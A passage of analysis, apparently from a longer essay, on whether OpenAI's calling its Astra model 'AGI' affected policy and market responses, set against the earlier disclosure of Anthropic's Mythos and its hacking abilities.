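Three kinds of evidence help separate the effect of the word "AGI" from the effect of the model: the reasons people gave, what they were doing before 3 September, and how they responded to similar models whose makers did not claim AGI. The first two suggest that the word did not prompt the main steps people took, because the calls for a slowdown cited safety failures and the American insistence on winning was already months old.

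A third comparison, with Anthropic's Mythos, is rougher but useful. Anthropic had not called the model AGI when it disclosed its hacking abilities in April, yet Bessent was still citing it to Congress in September. Officials could plan around the concrete threat Mythos posed to computer networks, but they couldn't learn from the term "AGI" what to defend.

Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Earlier in the week, before Brockman spoke, OpenAI had announced that it was restricting those abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The company was therefore limiting Astra because of specific, dangerous abilities while advertising it as AGI, a term with no agreed meaning.

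The evidence does not rule out a small effect from the word "AGI". The Navier–Stokes announcement, Huang's post, Coxon's resignation and Bessent's remarks all came within about two days, so nobody can separate their effects. Headlines about AGI may have made the week feel more urgent to people who would have acted anyway, much as Perón's fusion claim added urgency for officials in Moscow. If a laboratory privately moved up a training run, that would have left no public trace. Any such effect was too small to see in share prices, release dates or published policy.
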